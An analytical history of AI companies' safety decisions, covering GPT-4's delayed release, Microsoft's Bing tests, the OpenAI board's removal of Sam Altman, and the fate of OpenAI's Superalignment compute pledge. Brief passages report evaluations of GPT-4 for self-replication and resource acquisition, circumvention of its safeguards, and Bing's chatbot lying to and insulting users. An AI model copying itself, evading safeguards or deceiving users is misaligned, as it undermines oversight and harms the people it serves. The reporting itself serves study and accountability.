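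In 2020 Google executives cited safety when they refused to release a chatbot, and in 2023 they overruled a safety team to release its successor. The two decisions are close to a natural experiment on how much influence safety arguments had. By Google's account the model had improved in between, but it still made things up, and executives knew it. The larger change was commercial. Before ChatGPT, launching risked Google's reputation and waiting did no visible harm, but afterwards waiting threatened its search business. Safety staff had probably looked more powerful in 2020 than they were, because their advice happened to match the company's interests.

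ChatGPT's success also makes Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude look like a bigger sacrifice than it can have seemed at the time. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a report on "costly signals", which are statements or actions that are credible because the sender would lose something by going back on them. Helen Toner, then a director of OpenAI, co-wrote it. Anthropic did lose a great deal in the end by holding back Claude. But if OpenAI's own staff expected at most 100,000 users for ChatGPT, Anthropic's leaders are unlikely to have known in the summer of 2022 that they were giving up the lead in a huge new market, so the decision is weaker evidence of what they would knowingly sacrifice.

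### GPT-4, August 2022 to March 2023

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT, it already had a much stronger model, GPT-4. That model had finished training in August 2022, according to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*. OpenAI released it in March 2023, after spending six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements. One reason it took this time was what it called "acceleration risk", the danger that companies would race each other, let safety standards slip and speed up the arrival of more powerful AI.

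OpenAI recruited more than 50 outside experts to look for faults in GPT-4, including specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear risks. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI* (2023) describes those specialists' work. One tester connected an early version to other tools and used it to find and buy a substitute for a leukaemia drug, a method that could also work for dangerous compounds. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more harmful requests, and reported that the launch version was much safer in most cases, though people could still get around its protections.

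The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and gather resources without human help. The versions it tested were ineffective at this. But it never had the final version, which was better at solving problems, and it could not train the model further for the task. The Federation of American Scientists' *How Do OpenAI’s Efforts To Make GPT-4 “Safer” Stack Up* quotes a statement in which the centre called its own testing "insufficient for many reasons".

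OpenAI also hired forecasters with good track records to predict how different launch plans would affect acceleration. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says they predicted that waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce it. The forecasters could only advise, and OpenAI released the model anyway. OpenAI deserves some credit for seeking the forecasts and publishing them even though they were inconvenient.

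Holding back GPT-4 gave safety researchers several useful months and made rivals wait longer to see what the model could do. But partway through the delay, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which ran on a weaker model and set off the kind of race the delay was partly meant to prevent. By the time GPT-4 came out, the field as a whole had already begun to speed up.

### The test in India

Some people used GPT-4 well before OpenAI had finished testing it. OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review the most capable models before their first release or before either company put them into a product. Microsoft dates the board's processes to 2021. On paper, the board had authority that most insiders lack.

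According to the journalist Keach Hagey's book about OpenAI, as summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the joint board's approval, and Altman did not tell OpenAI's directors. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, but Toner later learned that it had approved only one.

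Press reports from early 2023 probably describe the same test. Microsoft had tried its Bing chatbot in India and Indonesia the previous November, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*. Fortune (2023) reported that users in India appear to have met its troubling behaviour months before a New York Times columnist made that behaviour famous by publishing a conversation in which the chatbot declared its love for him. Semafor criticised Microsoft for not disclosing the Indian test at first. Microsoft clearly ran tests there, but the claim that it skipped the safety review comes mainly from OpenAI's former directors, who later fell out with Altman.

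OpenAI's staff warned Microsoft against putting an unreleased version of GPT-4 into Bing too early, according to a Wall Street Journal report that TechYes recounted. Microsoft went ahead in February 2023. Within days, users found that the chatbot could insult them and lie to them, and Microsoft quickly limited its conversations.

OpenAI's caution over GPT-4 did not bind Microsoft, its most important partner. An early version was in public use through Bing a month before the official launch, and probably in India three months before that. The joint board could review only what the two companies brought to it, and OpenAI's directors could not enforce a rule if nobody told them it had been broken. The test in India was one of the warning signs that led them to dismiss Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

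## The OpenAI board's removal of Sam Altman, November 2023

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. Few insiders at any AI developer have had as much formal authority as these directors. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

At the time the public had little information beyond short statements and anonymous leaks. It knows far more now because most of the people involved have since testified under oath in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and left its board in 2018. Musk accused the company and Altman of abandoning its nonprofit mission. The case did not settle who was right about Altman. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the jury rejected Musk's claims because he had sued too late, without ruling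 on their merits. The witnesses also had their own interests. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, put his stake in the company at about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers.

### A board with a duty to a mission

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of work), benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a company that could take investors' money, and the nonprofit kept control of it. OpenAI's directors owed their duty to the mission, rather than to shareholders as in an ordinary company. The independent directors held no shares, so they had no financial reason to prefer profit. Microsoft, which had committed $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

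OpenAI's board had six members in November 2023. Altman ran the company with Greg Brockman, its president and the board's chairman, and Sutskever led its research. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of the research centre CSET. OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of the board remove any director in writing, without a formal meeting or warning. Sutskever and the independent directors made up a majority of four.

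The directors who removed Altman had only recently become a majority, after three others left the board for various reasons. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* from October 2025, Sutskever says he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year. It had not been feasible because he needed a board majority that was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The board could legally have dismissed Altman at any time that year, but those who wanted to do so lacked the votes.

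The opportunity might also have closed again. In October 2023 Toner's report on costly signals annoyed Altman and Sutskever. Sutskever remembered it as praising Anthropic and thought publishing it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director. He discussed with Altman whether she should leave the board, and at one point supported the idea. If an ally of Altman's had taken her seat, his opponents would have had three of the six votes.

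### Sutskever's memo and Murati's screenshots

Toner testified that the decision to remove Altman began when Sutskever confided his concerns to her (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). After several conversations, the independent directors asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots. He thought the request had probably come from D'Angelo. He sent the three directors a 52-page memo and, on its first page, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against each other. He also sent a memo criticising Brockman.

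Sutskever sent the memo by disappearing email because he feared leaks. He did not show it to Altman because he expected that Altman would "just find a way to make" the board's discussions "disappear". He told his questioners that he had thought dismissing Altman was the right response.

Sworn evidence indicates that Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, played a larger part than many people recognized in 2023, when they saw Sutskever as the leader of a revolt. She had supplied most or all of Sutskever's screenshots, and had complained directly to Altman more than a year earlier. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) quotes a September 2022 document in which she wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was generating "chaos and churn". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,'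 distrust* (2026) describes her testimony that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

The directors had their own complaints. Toner testified that there was "no one single cause" for Altman's removal. She listed his lack of candour, his resistance to oversight, his "manipulation of board processes" and the two executives' reports about his management, according to Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial*. She had first heard of ChatGPT's release because an employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. In May 2024 she had said publicly that Altman concealed his ownership of OpenAI's startup fund and gave the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

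Altman told the jury that he "was not trying to deceive the board" and that there had been "misunderstandings", ABC7 News reported.

Much of the memo was second-hand. In one part, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the views of Jason Kwon, a senior OpenAI executive, on OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board. The dispute was about GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of GPT-4. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he had never asked Kwon about it and did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board. He had also relied on Murati for a claim about why Altman left an earlier job. He answered "It didn't occur to me" when asked why he had not spoken to the people named in the memo.

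The memo suggested people the directors could talk to, but Sutskever could not recall discussing this with the directors. He has since concluded that second-hand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation". The directors dismissed a popular chief executive on evidence that came largely from one of his deputies, Murati, without making sure that she would defend their decision. This does not show that the accusations were false, and Murati stood by her own criticisms under oath.

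### From the dismissal to the settlement

On Thursday 16 November, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. On Friday they told Altman by video call, minutes before his dismissal took effect. OpenAI (2023) then announced that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had made it harder for the board to do its job. It mentioned a "deliberative review process" but gave no example of what he had said or concealed. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, though they expected him to stay on as an employee. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers did so soon after.

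The directors had not warned Microsoft either. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he could not get clear answers from them about their reasons and called their handling of the removal "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*.

On Saturday 18 November, investors began pressing for Altman's return. They included Thrive Capital, which was leading a sale of OpenAI shares at a valuation of $86 billion. That sale was now in doubt. OpenAI's executives told the directors at a meeting that the company would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled Toner replying that it would be consistent with the mission. He could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but did not think this was such a case.

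That weekend the directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic. According to news reports in 2023, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned down an approach from OpenAI's board. Anthropic sounds keener in Sutskever's account. He remembered a call on which its leaders were excited about a merger that would put them in charge of OpenAI, though they also raised practical obstacles that soon ended the talks. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all, but did not know which side had approached the other first.

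On Sunday 19 November, Altman went to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, with Nadella mediating. By then Murati was trying to bring him back. Her texts with Altman indicate that she had rehired him and that D'Angelo knew. The directors instead replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch, after at least two other technology executives had reportedly turned the job down. They also issued a second statement, saying that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Murati told Nadella that she would not put her name on it. When Altman asked her at about 2:30 a.m. how things were going, she told him they were "very bad".

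On Monday 20 November, Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research group at the company, and it was willing to hire the rest of OpenAI's staff. By one count, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to join the two men unless the directors resigned. Murati was the first to sign. Sutskever also signed, three days after Altman's dismissal, and publicly apologised for his part in it. Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign".

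On Tuesday 21 November, the two sides settled. Altman returned as chief executive and agreed to an investigation of his conduct, but he and Brockman did not get their board seats back. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, while D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and the economist Larry Summers took the third seat. The jury in Musk's case later saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors.

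### Why almost everyone signed

Several employees who signed the November 2023 letter have since given reasons other than confidence in Altman, though at the time the letter looked like an almost unanimous endorsement of him. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury she signed because she feared staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. A trial report that Sarkariforms reposted quotes her as saying that Altman's return seemed the best way for OpenAI "to not disintegrate".

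Sutskever's explanation is similar. He testified that he reversed himself because he was concerned that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and he described the step as "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v Altman day 9 Microsoft OpenAI witnesses defend evolving partnership* (2026). Someone who still believed everything in the memo could have signed for that reason. Toner has also said that many employees feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. Once most of their colleagues had signed, employees risked little by adding their names, but holding out would have been awkward if Altman came back.

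These accounts cover only a handful of the signers and come from people with reasons to explain away their signatures. Many other signers clearly supported Altman. Senior researchers resigned on the first evening, before anyone had organised a letter or Microsoft had made an offer, and dozens more employees announced that they were leaving when the board appointed Shear. The letter said little about Altman's honesty. It criticised "the process" by which the directors had dismissed him and their decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive. According to Toner, Murati had told the directors that she did not want the position unless they could "legitimize" their decision.

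Money gave employees another reason to sign. Those with shares to sell would have lost a great deal if the share sale, which valued OpenAI at $86 billion, had fallen through, and more if the company had collapsed. Sutskever testified that he had not been worried about losing his own shares, though his lawyer stopped him from saying what they were worth. For most of the staff, self-interest, loyalty and concern about what would happen to OpenAI's work all favoured Altman's return, so the signatures cannot show how much each motive mattered. The threat to resign could work whatever their motives, because the directors would have lost the same people.

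### The WilmerHale review

In December 2023 a committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate the dismissal. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings, announced its "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman, and put Altman back on the board.

According to the summary, WilmerHale found that the former directors had acted within their "broad discretion" and that their public statement had accurately described their decision and reasons. But it also found that they had acted on a shortened timetable, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. They had expected the dismissal to ease OpenAI's management problems and had not foreseen that it would destabilise the company. The firm concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal".

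That conclusion does not show that the directors were wrong, because a board can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even if his conduct does not require it. The summary also does not cover whether Altman had misled the directors. Some critics inferred from its wording that WilmerHale had found no lies, reasoning that lying to a board would surely require dismissal. Others thought the wording had been chosen to avoid the subject. Many employees had expected a written report, which might have settled the question, but OpenAI never released one.

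Critics also objected that the review was too narrow because it concentrated on the events of November. This is only partly fair, since according to the summary WilmerHale also considered management problems, some raised by the former board and others that the firm found itself. The review's independence is harder to judge. The committee answered to a board formed in the deal that brought Altman back, and a finding against him would have reopened a crisis in which the company had nearly lost most of its staff. Sutskever said under oath that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, but that he had been too far removed from the investigation to assess it. D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman, was on the board that unanimously declared Altman the right leader four months later. OpenAI's announcement did not explain why D'Angelo had changed his mind, or whether he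 had simply accepted that the dispute was lost.

### Was it about safety?

Later evidence gives little support to many people's assumption in 2023 that the directors had acted to stop something dangerous. WilmerHale found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and Murati called her own concerns "completely management related". News reports at the time had connected the dismissal to Q*, an OpenAI research project on mathematical reasoning that some staff had reportedly raised with the board.

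Safety was still part of the dispute. Sutskever wrote in his memo that Altman had created "an environment not conducive to the development of safe artificial general intelligence", Piedmont Exedra reported. Toner complained that Altman had misinformed the board about safety processes, and she had found that he overstated what the Deployment Safety Board had approved for GPT-4. Directors who rely on a chief executive for nearly all their information cannot oversee safety if they think he misleads them, so safety was part of the reason these directors cared about candour.

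This was difficult to argue in public because a pattern of small deceptions takes many examples to establish, and the directors published none. A warning about one dangerous model would have been easy to understand, but it might not have won over the staff either. Campbell worked on safety and signed for Altman's return because she thought the alternative was worse. She might have accepted such a warning and still preferred OpenAI to Microsoft as the place to deal with the model.

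### Why the directors gave in

Poor preparation certainly hurt the directors. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way", a serious misjudgement by someone who had worked with them for eight years. The directors had some reason for speed and secrecy before the vote, because a warning would have given Altman time to rally investors and staff. That reason no longer applied once they had dismissed him, but they still said almost nothing about what he had done, even to the head of the company's largest investor.

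Murati was probably the person who could have helped the directors most. She and Sutskever were among OpenAI's most senior technical leaders and had together supplied much of the evidence. If both had told a staff meeting on Friday what they had told the directors, employees would have heard the case from colleagues they respected. Toner testified that Murati was instead "strikingly unsupportive" and "totally uninterested" in telling her team about her part in the decision. According to Field, Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that she could determine the outcome herself.

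Toner has an interest in blaming Murati, and the directors should have settled the question with Murati before making her interim chief executive. They may also have stayed silent partly because publishing Murati's screenshots would have exposed her as a source when they needed her to run the company. Without the screenshots, they had less evidence to present.

The threat from Microsoft would have remained even if the board had prepared better. Microsoft supplied OpenAI's supercomputers and cloud computing, and held a licence to use and sell OpenAI's technology. It had also won the right to take part in "major decisions" affecting how it commercialised that technology. Nadella told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". In court he said that this remark was about the technology, and that if OpenAI had imploded, Microsoft would still have had its position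 in the AI under development. The American Bazaar reported that, within 24 hours of Altman's dismissal, Microsoft had completed the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire him and his colleagues.

Belfield defines bargaining power by weighing what each side would lose if talks broke down. By that definition, Microsoft's offer greatly strengthened OpenAI's staff, who could already do great damage by leaving, because it reduced what they would lose. They could go on working with the same colleagues and the same chief executive, on computers from the same supplier. By comparison, about 5% of Google's workforce opposed Project Maven and only a dozen or so resigned, while 97% of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together.

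Nobody knows how many employees would have gone to Microsoft. Murati asked Nadella for a public show of support because she feared losing researchers to "Demis or Elon", meaning Google DeepMind and Musk's company xAI. Nadella had the same fear. Courthouse News reported his testimony that he wanted "to hang on to the band" and to keep Altman from joining or founding a competitor. Microsoft, like OpenAI, would have lost if the staff had scattered, so Nadella had good reason to prefer that OpenAI survive under Altman. But the directors could use this as leverage over him only if they were prepared to let the staff scatter.

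Microsoft's offer best explains why the directors gave in, and the directors' silence helps explain why so many employees were willing to use that offer. If the board had published its evidence and kept Murati's support, it might have kept enough employees to continue under a new chief executive, though the company would have been smaller and in need of money. Employees were harder to keep because they held shares, but money alone does not explain the resignations on the first evening or the safety staff who signed because they feared Microsoft.

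### What a legal right to decide was worth

The four directors had a clear right to dismiss Altman, which WilmerHale confirmed, and no court or shareholder overruled them. There is also no doubt that they caused his removal, since they signed the document that dismissed him, whereas the influence of the Google staff who opposed Maven is less certain. The removal lasted less than a week because running OpenAI depended on people and computers that the directors did not control.

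The directors could still bargain, because Altman could not lawfully return, and nobody could replace them, until they agreed. In exchange they got an investigation, kept D'Angelo on the board and kept Altman and Brockman off it. But the investigation ended in a declaration of confidence in Altman, and he was a director again by March 2024. The new board also announced an anonymous whistleblower hotline, a stronger conflict-of-interest policy and a committee devoted to the mission. These were real changes, but much smaller than replacing the chief executive, and they left the new directors to decide how firmly to oversee Altman.

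The directors had far more legal power than practical control. Toner argued that the mission could justify destroying OpenAI, and in principle she was right, since the directors had a duty to humanity and none to keep a company alive. But destroying OpenAI would have served that duty only if it had stopped or improved the work. More likely, many of the same researchers would have continued the work at Microsoft, under directors who owed their duty to shareholders, and the nonprofit would have kept full control of a company with few people left.

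A board may be more effective when it uses its authority to block a release than when it uses it to replace a chief executive. A new chief executive can achieve little unless staff, investors and suppliers cooperate, but blocking a release mainly requires people to wait. It seems very unlikely that 97% of a company's staff would resign over a two-month delay. OpenAI's directors never tried to block a release, and they would have needed to know about one in time to stop it.

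If AI systems took over most of a company's research, a staff walkout would be less of a threat, and directors might find it easier to insist on a decision that employees disliked. But they would depend even more on whoever supplied the company's computers. In November 2023, OpenAI's supplier was Microsoft, which had already prepared to continue without the board.

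## The promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI's safety researchers also depended on computers that other people controlled. On 5 July 2023, four months before the board dismissed Altman, OpenAI announced a research team called Superalignment and promised a large amount of computing power for the problem the team would work on. By May 2024, both of the team's leaders had resigned and OpenAI had broken up the team.

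### What the team was for

Alignment research is work on making AI systems do what people intend. In 2023 OpenAI relied heavily on a method in which people judged a model's answers and the company trained the model to give more answers like the ones they preferred. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) argued that this method would not work for superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, because people could not reliably supervise it. OpenAI thought superintelligence could arrive within the decade and might cause human extinction. The company admitted that it had no way to control such a system, and set a goal of solving the core technical problems within four years.

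Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. Leike said most of the company's existing alignment team had joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

OpenAI's Superalignment team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to have it do much more of that research. First, the team needed good reasons to trust the system. They would use AI to help people check work that was too hard to judge unaided, and to search models automatically for bad behaviour and for warning signs in their internal workings. They would also deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether their tests caught the worst problems.

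Nearly all of this takes a lot of computing power, partly because some safety research needs large models, as Anthropic had also argued. Training a deliberately misaligned model also takes computing power, and the developer can't sell that model. OpenAI has since written that independent researchers often find it difficult to do work that needs frontier models and "significant compute" (computing power). Safety researchers at a developer have easier access to chips, but their colleagues want the same chips to run products and train the next model.

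### What the wording allowed

OpenAI promised to dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to aligning superintelligence. This covered only compute the company had already secured, but it could easily be read as a fifth of everything the company would have. The South China Morning Post left out the words "to date", reporting that OpenAI was dedicating 20% of the computing power "it has secured over the next four years". Leike wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount", which did not clarify the limit.

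OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured "to date", meaning by July 2023, and a fixed amount becomes a small share of a fast-growing total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that OpenAI's capacity supplies 1 unit of computing in the first year and triples each year after that. Over four years it supplies 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. A fifth of the first year's supply is 0.2 units, or 0.5% of the four-year total.

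| What OpenAI sets aside | Units over four years | Share of all 40 units |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth of its whole capacity, every year | 8 | 20% |
| 0.2 units, every year | 0.8 | 2% |
| 0.2 units, once | 0.2 | 0.5% |

If OpenAI reserved 0.2 units every year, alignment research would get 20% of the company's computing power in the first year but less than 1% in the fourth. The word "secured" was also vague. If it included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received, the promise covered more computing power than the table suggests.

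OpenAI did not say when it would provide the computing power either. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites one person familiar with the team's work, who said the team never learned whether to expect 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of the total in the fourth. Waiting would make the promise much easier to keep, because the 0.2 units in the illustration would take up a fifth of the company's capacity in the first year but only about 0.7% in the last. The four years end in July 2027, so OpenAI could still keep its promise in the narrowest sense.

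Even the smallest amount in the table would have been valuable if the team had received it at the start. The team had about 25 members when it closed, and a fifth of a leading developer's computing power for a year would have been a very large budget for a group that size.

### What the team received

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received anything close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got far less, from the regular budget that the company reviewed every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between reviews, but OpenAI's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and other executives, including Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. One source said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

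The sources did not quantify the share of computing power the team received. They were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their OpenAI equity, and they may have sympathised with the team. But Leike made a similar complaint under his own name, and when OpenAI later defended its record, it did not claim to have given the team the computing power. OpenAI might reasonably have doubted that such a small team could use a fifth of its capacity in the first year, but that would not explain why executives refused the team's smaller requests.

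The sources disagreed about when the trouble began. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman, which Sutskever had voted for. One said the team had been short of computing power from the beginning. Both accounts may be right. Sutskever never went back to work at OpenAI after Altman returned, and he no longer helped direct the team. According to Kahn's sources, he had been the only member with enough influence to secure computing power for it. If so, whether OpenAI kept its public promise depended in practice on his influence.

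### The resignations and OpenAI's reply

OpenAI announced Sutskever's departure in mid-May 2024. Leike posted "I resigned" on 15 May and gave his reasons two days later. He had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities, and the dispute had "finally reached a breaking point", according to Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI*. He wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Goldman (2024) reported that he also urged the remaining employees to change OpenAI's culture, telling them "I am counting on you".

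OpenAI then told the rest of the team that it was disbanding the group and moving them to other jobs in the company. Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work to match the stakes of each new model". Kahn took this to mean that they favoured testing models under development over theoretical work on controlling more powerful ones later. OpenAI had created Superalignment to prepare for systems that did not yet exist, so it was changing its priorities as well as its organisation.

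Leike could no longer argue for computing power from inside, but publicity about the team's end pressured OpenAI to explain itself. In a July 2024 letter, U.S. senators asked whether OpenAI still planned to "dedicate 20 percent of its computing resources to research on AI safety" (U.S. Senate, 2024). OpenAI replied that it did, and that it had always meant the commitment to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. NDTV quoted a post in which Altman restated the promise as "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company".

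OpenAI had some basis for saying that the promise was never meant for one team. In its 2023 announcement, it called Superalignment its "chief basic research bet" but expected "many teams to contribute". The announcement gives much less support for counting all safety work. OpenAI promised the computing power for aligning superintelligence, and it described the new team's work as "in addition to existing work" on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. Under the 2024 version of the promise, OpenAI could count work it would have had to do anyway to sell a chatbot.

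Altman's post also left out the limit to computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023. This made the promise sound larger, although the broader definition of safety made it easier to keep. When OpenAI answered questions about the pledge, it gave no figure for the computing power that safety research had received. The resignations and the questions that followed had led to a new statement of the promise, but not to any evidence that anyone got more computing power.

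### What the team achieved anyway

In December 2023 the team published a paper on experiments in which a less powerful AI model successfully controlled a more powerful one. Nobody can yet test how people would supervise a superintelligence, so the weaker model stood in for the people and the stronger one for the superintelligence. The paper gave other researchers a way to study the problem with existing models, but success with them does not show that the method would work on a system far smarter than any person.

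OpenAI also used the announcement to recruit. It urged successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment to "make the switch", and the promise of scarce computing power probably made the offer more attractive. Anyone who joined for that reason had cause to feel misled, but may still have learned skills useful elsewhere. Since most of the earlier alignment team joined the new group, some of its research would probably have happened without the new name or the pledge.

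Some members kept working at OpenAI after the team closed. In *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes considered whether they might do more good inside the main research division than in a separate group, though he thought critics had good reason to doubt it. Fortune named eight OpenAI safety researchers who left after Sutskever and Leike, including John Schulman, one of the company's founders. Schulman went to Anthropic, as Leike had done. OpenAI, whose conduct they had been trying to improve, could no longer draw on their knowledge, though it remained available to the field.

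### The teams that followed

OpenAI also kept reorganising its other safety groups. Miles Brundage led one called AGI Readiness, which OpenAI dissolved when he resigned in October 2024. Rosie Campbell, the safety employee who had signed the letter for Altman's return, worked there. She testified in 2026 that the company had offered members the chance to find other jobs at OpenAI, but that she saw none where she could focus on the work she wanted to do, and she left. According to Piedmont Exedra, she told the jury that OpenAI would struggle to achieve its mission without such work.

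In September 2024 Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. It was meant to promote OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone and had little in common with Superalignment, though several news reports describe it as Superalignment's successor. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team had seven employees when OpenAI closed it in early 2026. OpenAI moved them to other teams and made Achiam its "chief futurist". According to a timeline in Gizmodo, he resigned in July, four days before news broke that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving too.

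Heidecke's group had handled more of OpenAI's everyday safety work, including tests for dangerous capabilities. As he left, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, whose title became vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* also reported critics' argument that a safety team has less power to delay a product when the team reports to the people developing the model.

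Superalignment's history offers limited support to either view. The team was separate and had its own leaders, including the company's chief scientist, but it still had to ask other executives for computing power. Formal independence is of little use to a team without its own budget. Moving safety staff into research does not give them a budget either, and it may make it harder for outsiders to see how much the company spends on safety.

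A dispute over another group followed within weeks. The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping people make biological weapons or attack computer networks. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July and divided its work by subject among senior staff in other teams. OpenAI denied this in a statement to The Next Web for its article *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), saying that the team still existed and that the leaders for each subject all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. Both sides agree that different people lead the work on different risks. They mainly disagree about whether those people still form one team.

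Dylan Scandinaro, who had led Preparedness for about five months, stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI that improves itself. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) listed Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, among the senior people who left. It also cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a "messy reorganization".

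Frequent reorganisation makes promises harder to enforce. By the end of 2026, both people who had signed the 2023 announcement had left OpenAI, and the team they had led no longer existed, so it could not ask for the computing power it had been promised. Closing a team does not always end its work, however, and OpenAI did slow some of its training in August 2026 over safety concerns.

### How OpenAI could have made the promise enforceable

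OpenAI's 2023 promise had no baseline, no schedule, no one named as responsible for it and no published accounts of the computing power used. OpenAI could have set a baseline by recording how many hours of chip time its July 2023 capacity supplied each month, and whether that figure included chips on order. It would have had commercial reasons to keep the figure secret, but an outside auditor could have checked it and published only the percentage that went to alignment.

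A schedule would have set a minimum amount of computing power for each quarter. OpenAI already reviewed its computing budget every quarter, so this would have added little work. The team could then have shown by the end of 2023 that the company was falling behind. Without a schedule, executives could refuse every request and still say that the computing power would come later.

The owner would have needed authority to allocate the reserved capacity without anyone else's approval. Leike was responsible for the research, but McGrew and other executives decided on the team's requests. The owner would also have needed a body to complain to if the capacity did not arrive. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation says it now has a Safety and Security Committee that oversees safety practices across the company, and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano is joining it. A committee like this could receive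 regular figures and question executives about any shortfall.

Published accounts would have had to explain which work counted, because a company can meet almost any target by widening the definition of safety. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI introduced a system to monitor its riskiest work. The system adds about 20% to the computing power needed for whatever it covers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the pledge, but monitoring is a safety effort, so OpenAI could count it under Altman's 2024 wording. In the illustration above, monitoring 4% of the fourth year's computing would use about 0.22 units, which is more than the entire single allotment, and none of it would go to research on superintelligence.

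Altman also told the journalist Alex Heath in August that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi. He may well be right, and such a shift could be worth more than the original promise. But outsiders have no baseline or breakdown, so they can't tell how much went to each. Altman's newer promise to give outside safety evaluators "employee level" access has a similar weakness. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, found that the pilot programme looked much more restrictive.

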